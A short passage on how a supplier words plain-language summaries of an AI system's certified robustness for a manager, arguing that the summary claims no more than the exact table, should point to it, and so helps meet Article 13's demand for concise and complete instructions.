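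A supplier can avoid this by letting the plain version of a statement claim less than the exact one, but never more. "No change too small to see will alter the answer" breaks this rule. The buyer's paragraph follows it by excluding blurring. An extremely faint blur might fall within the limit, but leaving out that detail costs the manager only a little information and doesn't create a false belief.

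Only someone who understands the full table can check this, by going through the plain version sentence by sentence and looking for a case in which the table is true and the sentence is false. For example, a successful attack with a sticker would make "certified 99.9% secure" false while the table remained true.

The manager can't use the plain wording to work out whether a particular edit falls within the limit, and would have to ask the supplier or consult the table. So each short version should include a reference to the full one. This also helps to meet Article 13, which requires instructions to be both concise and complete. A single text can hardly be both for a reader at the gate, but a short statement accompanied by a full table comes close.
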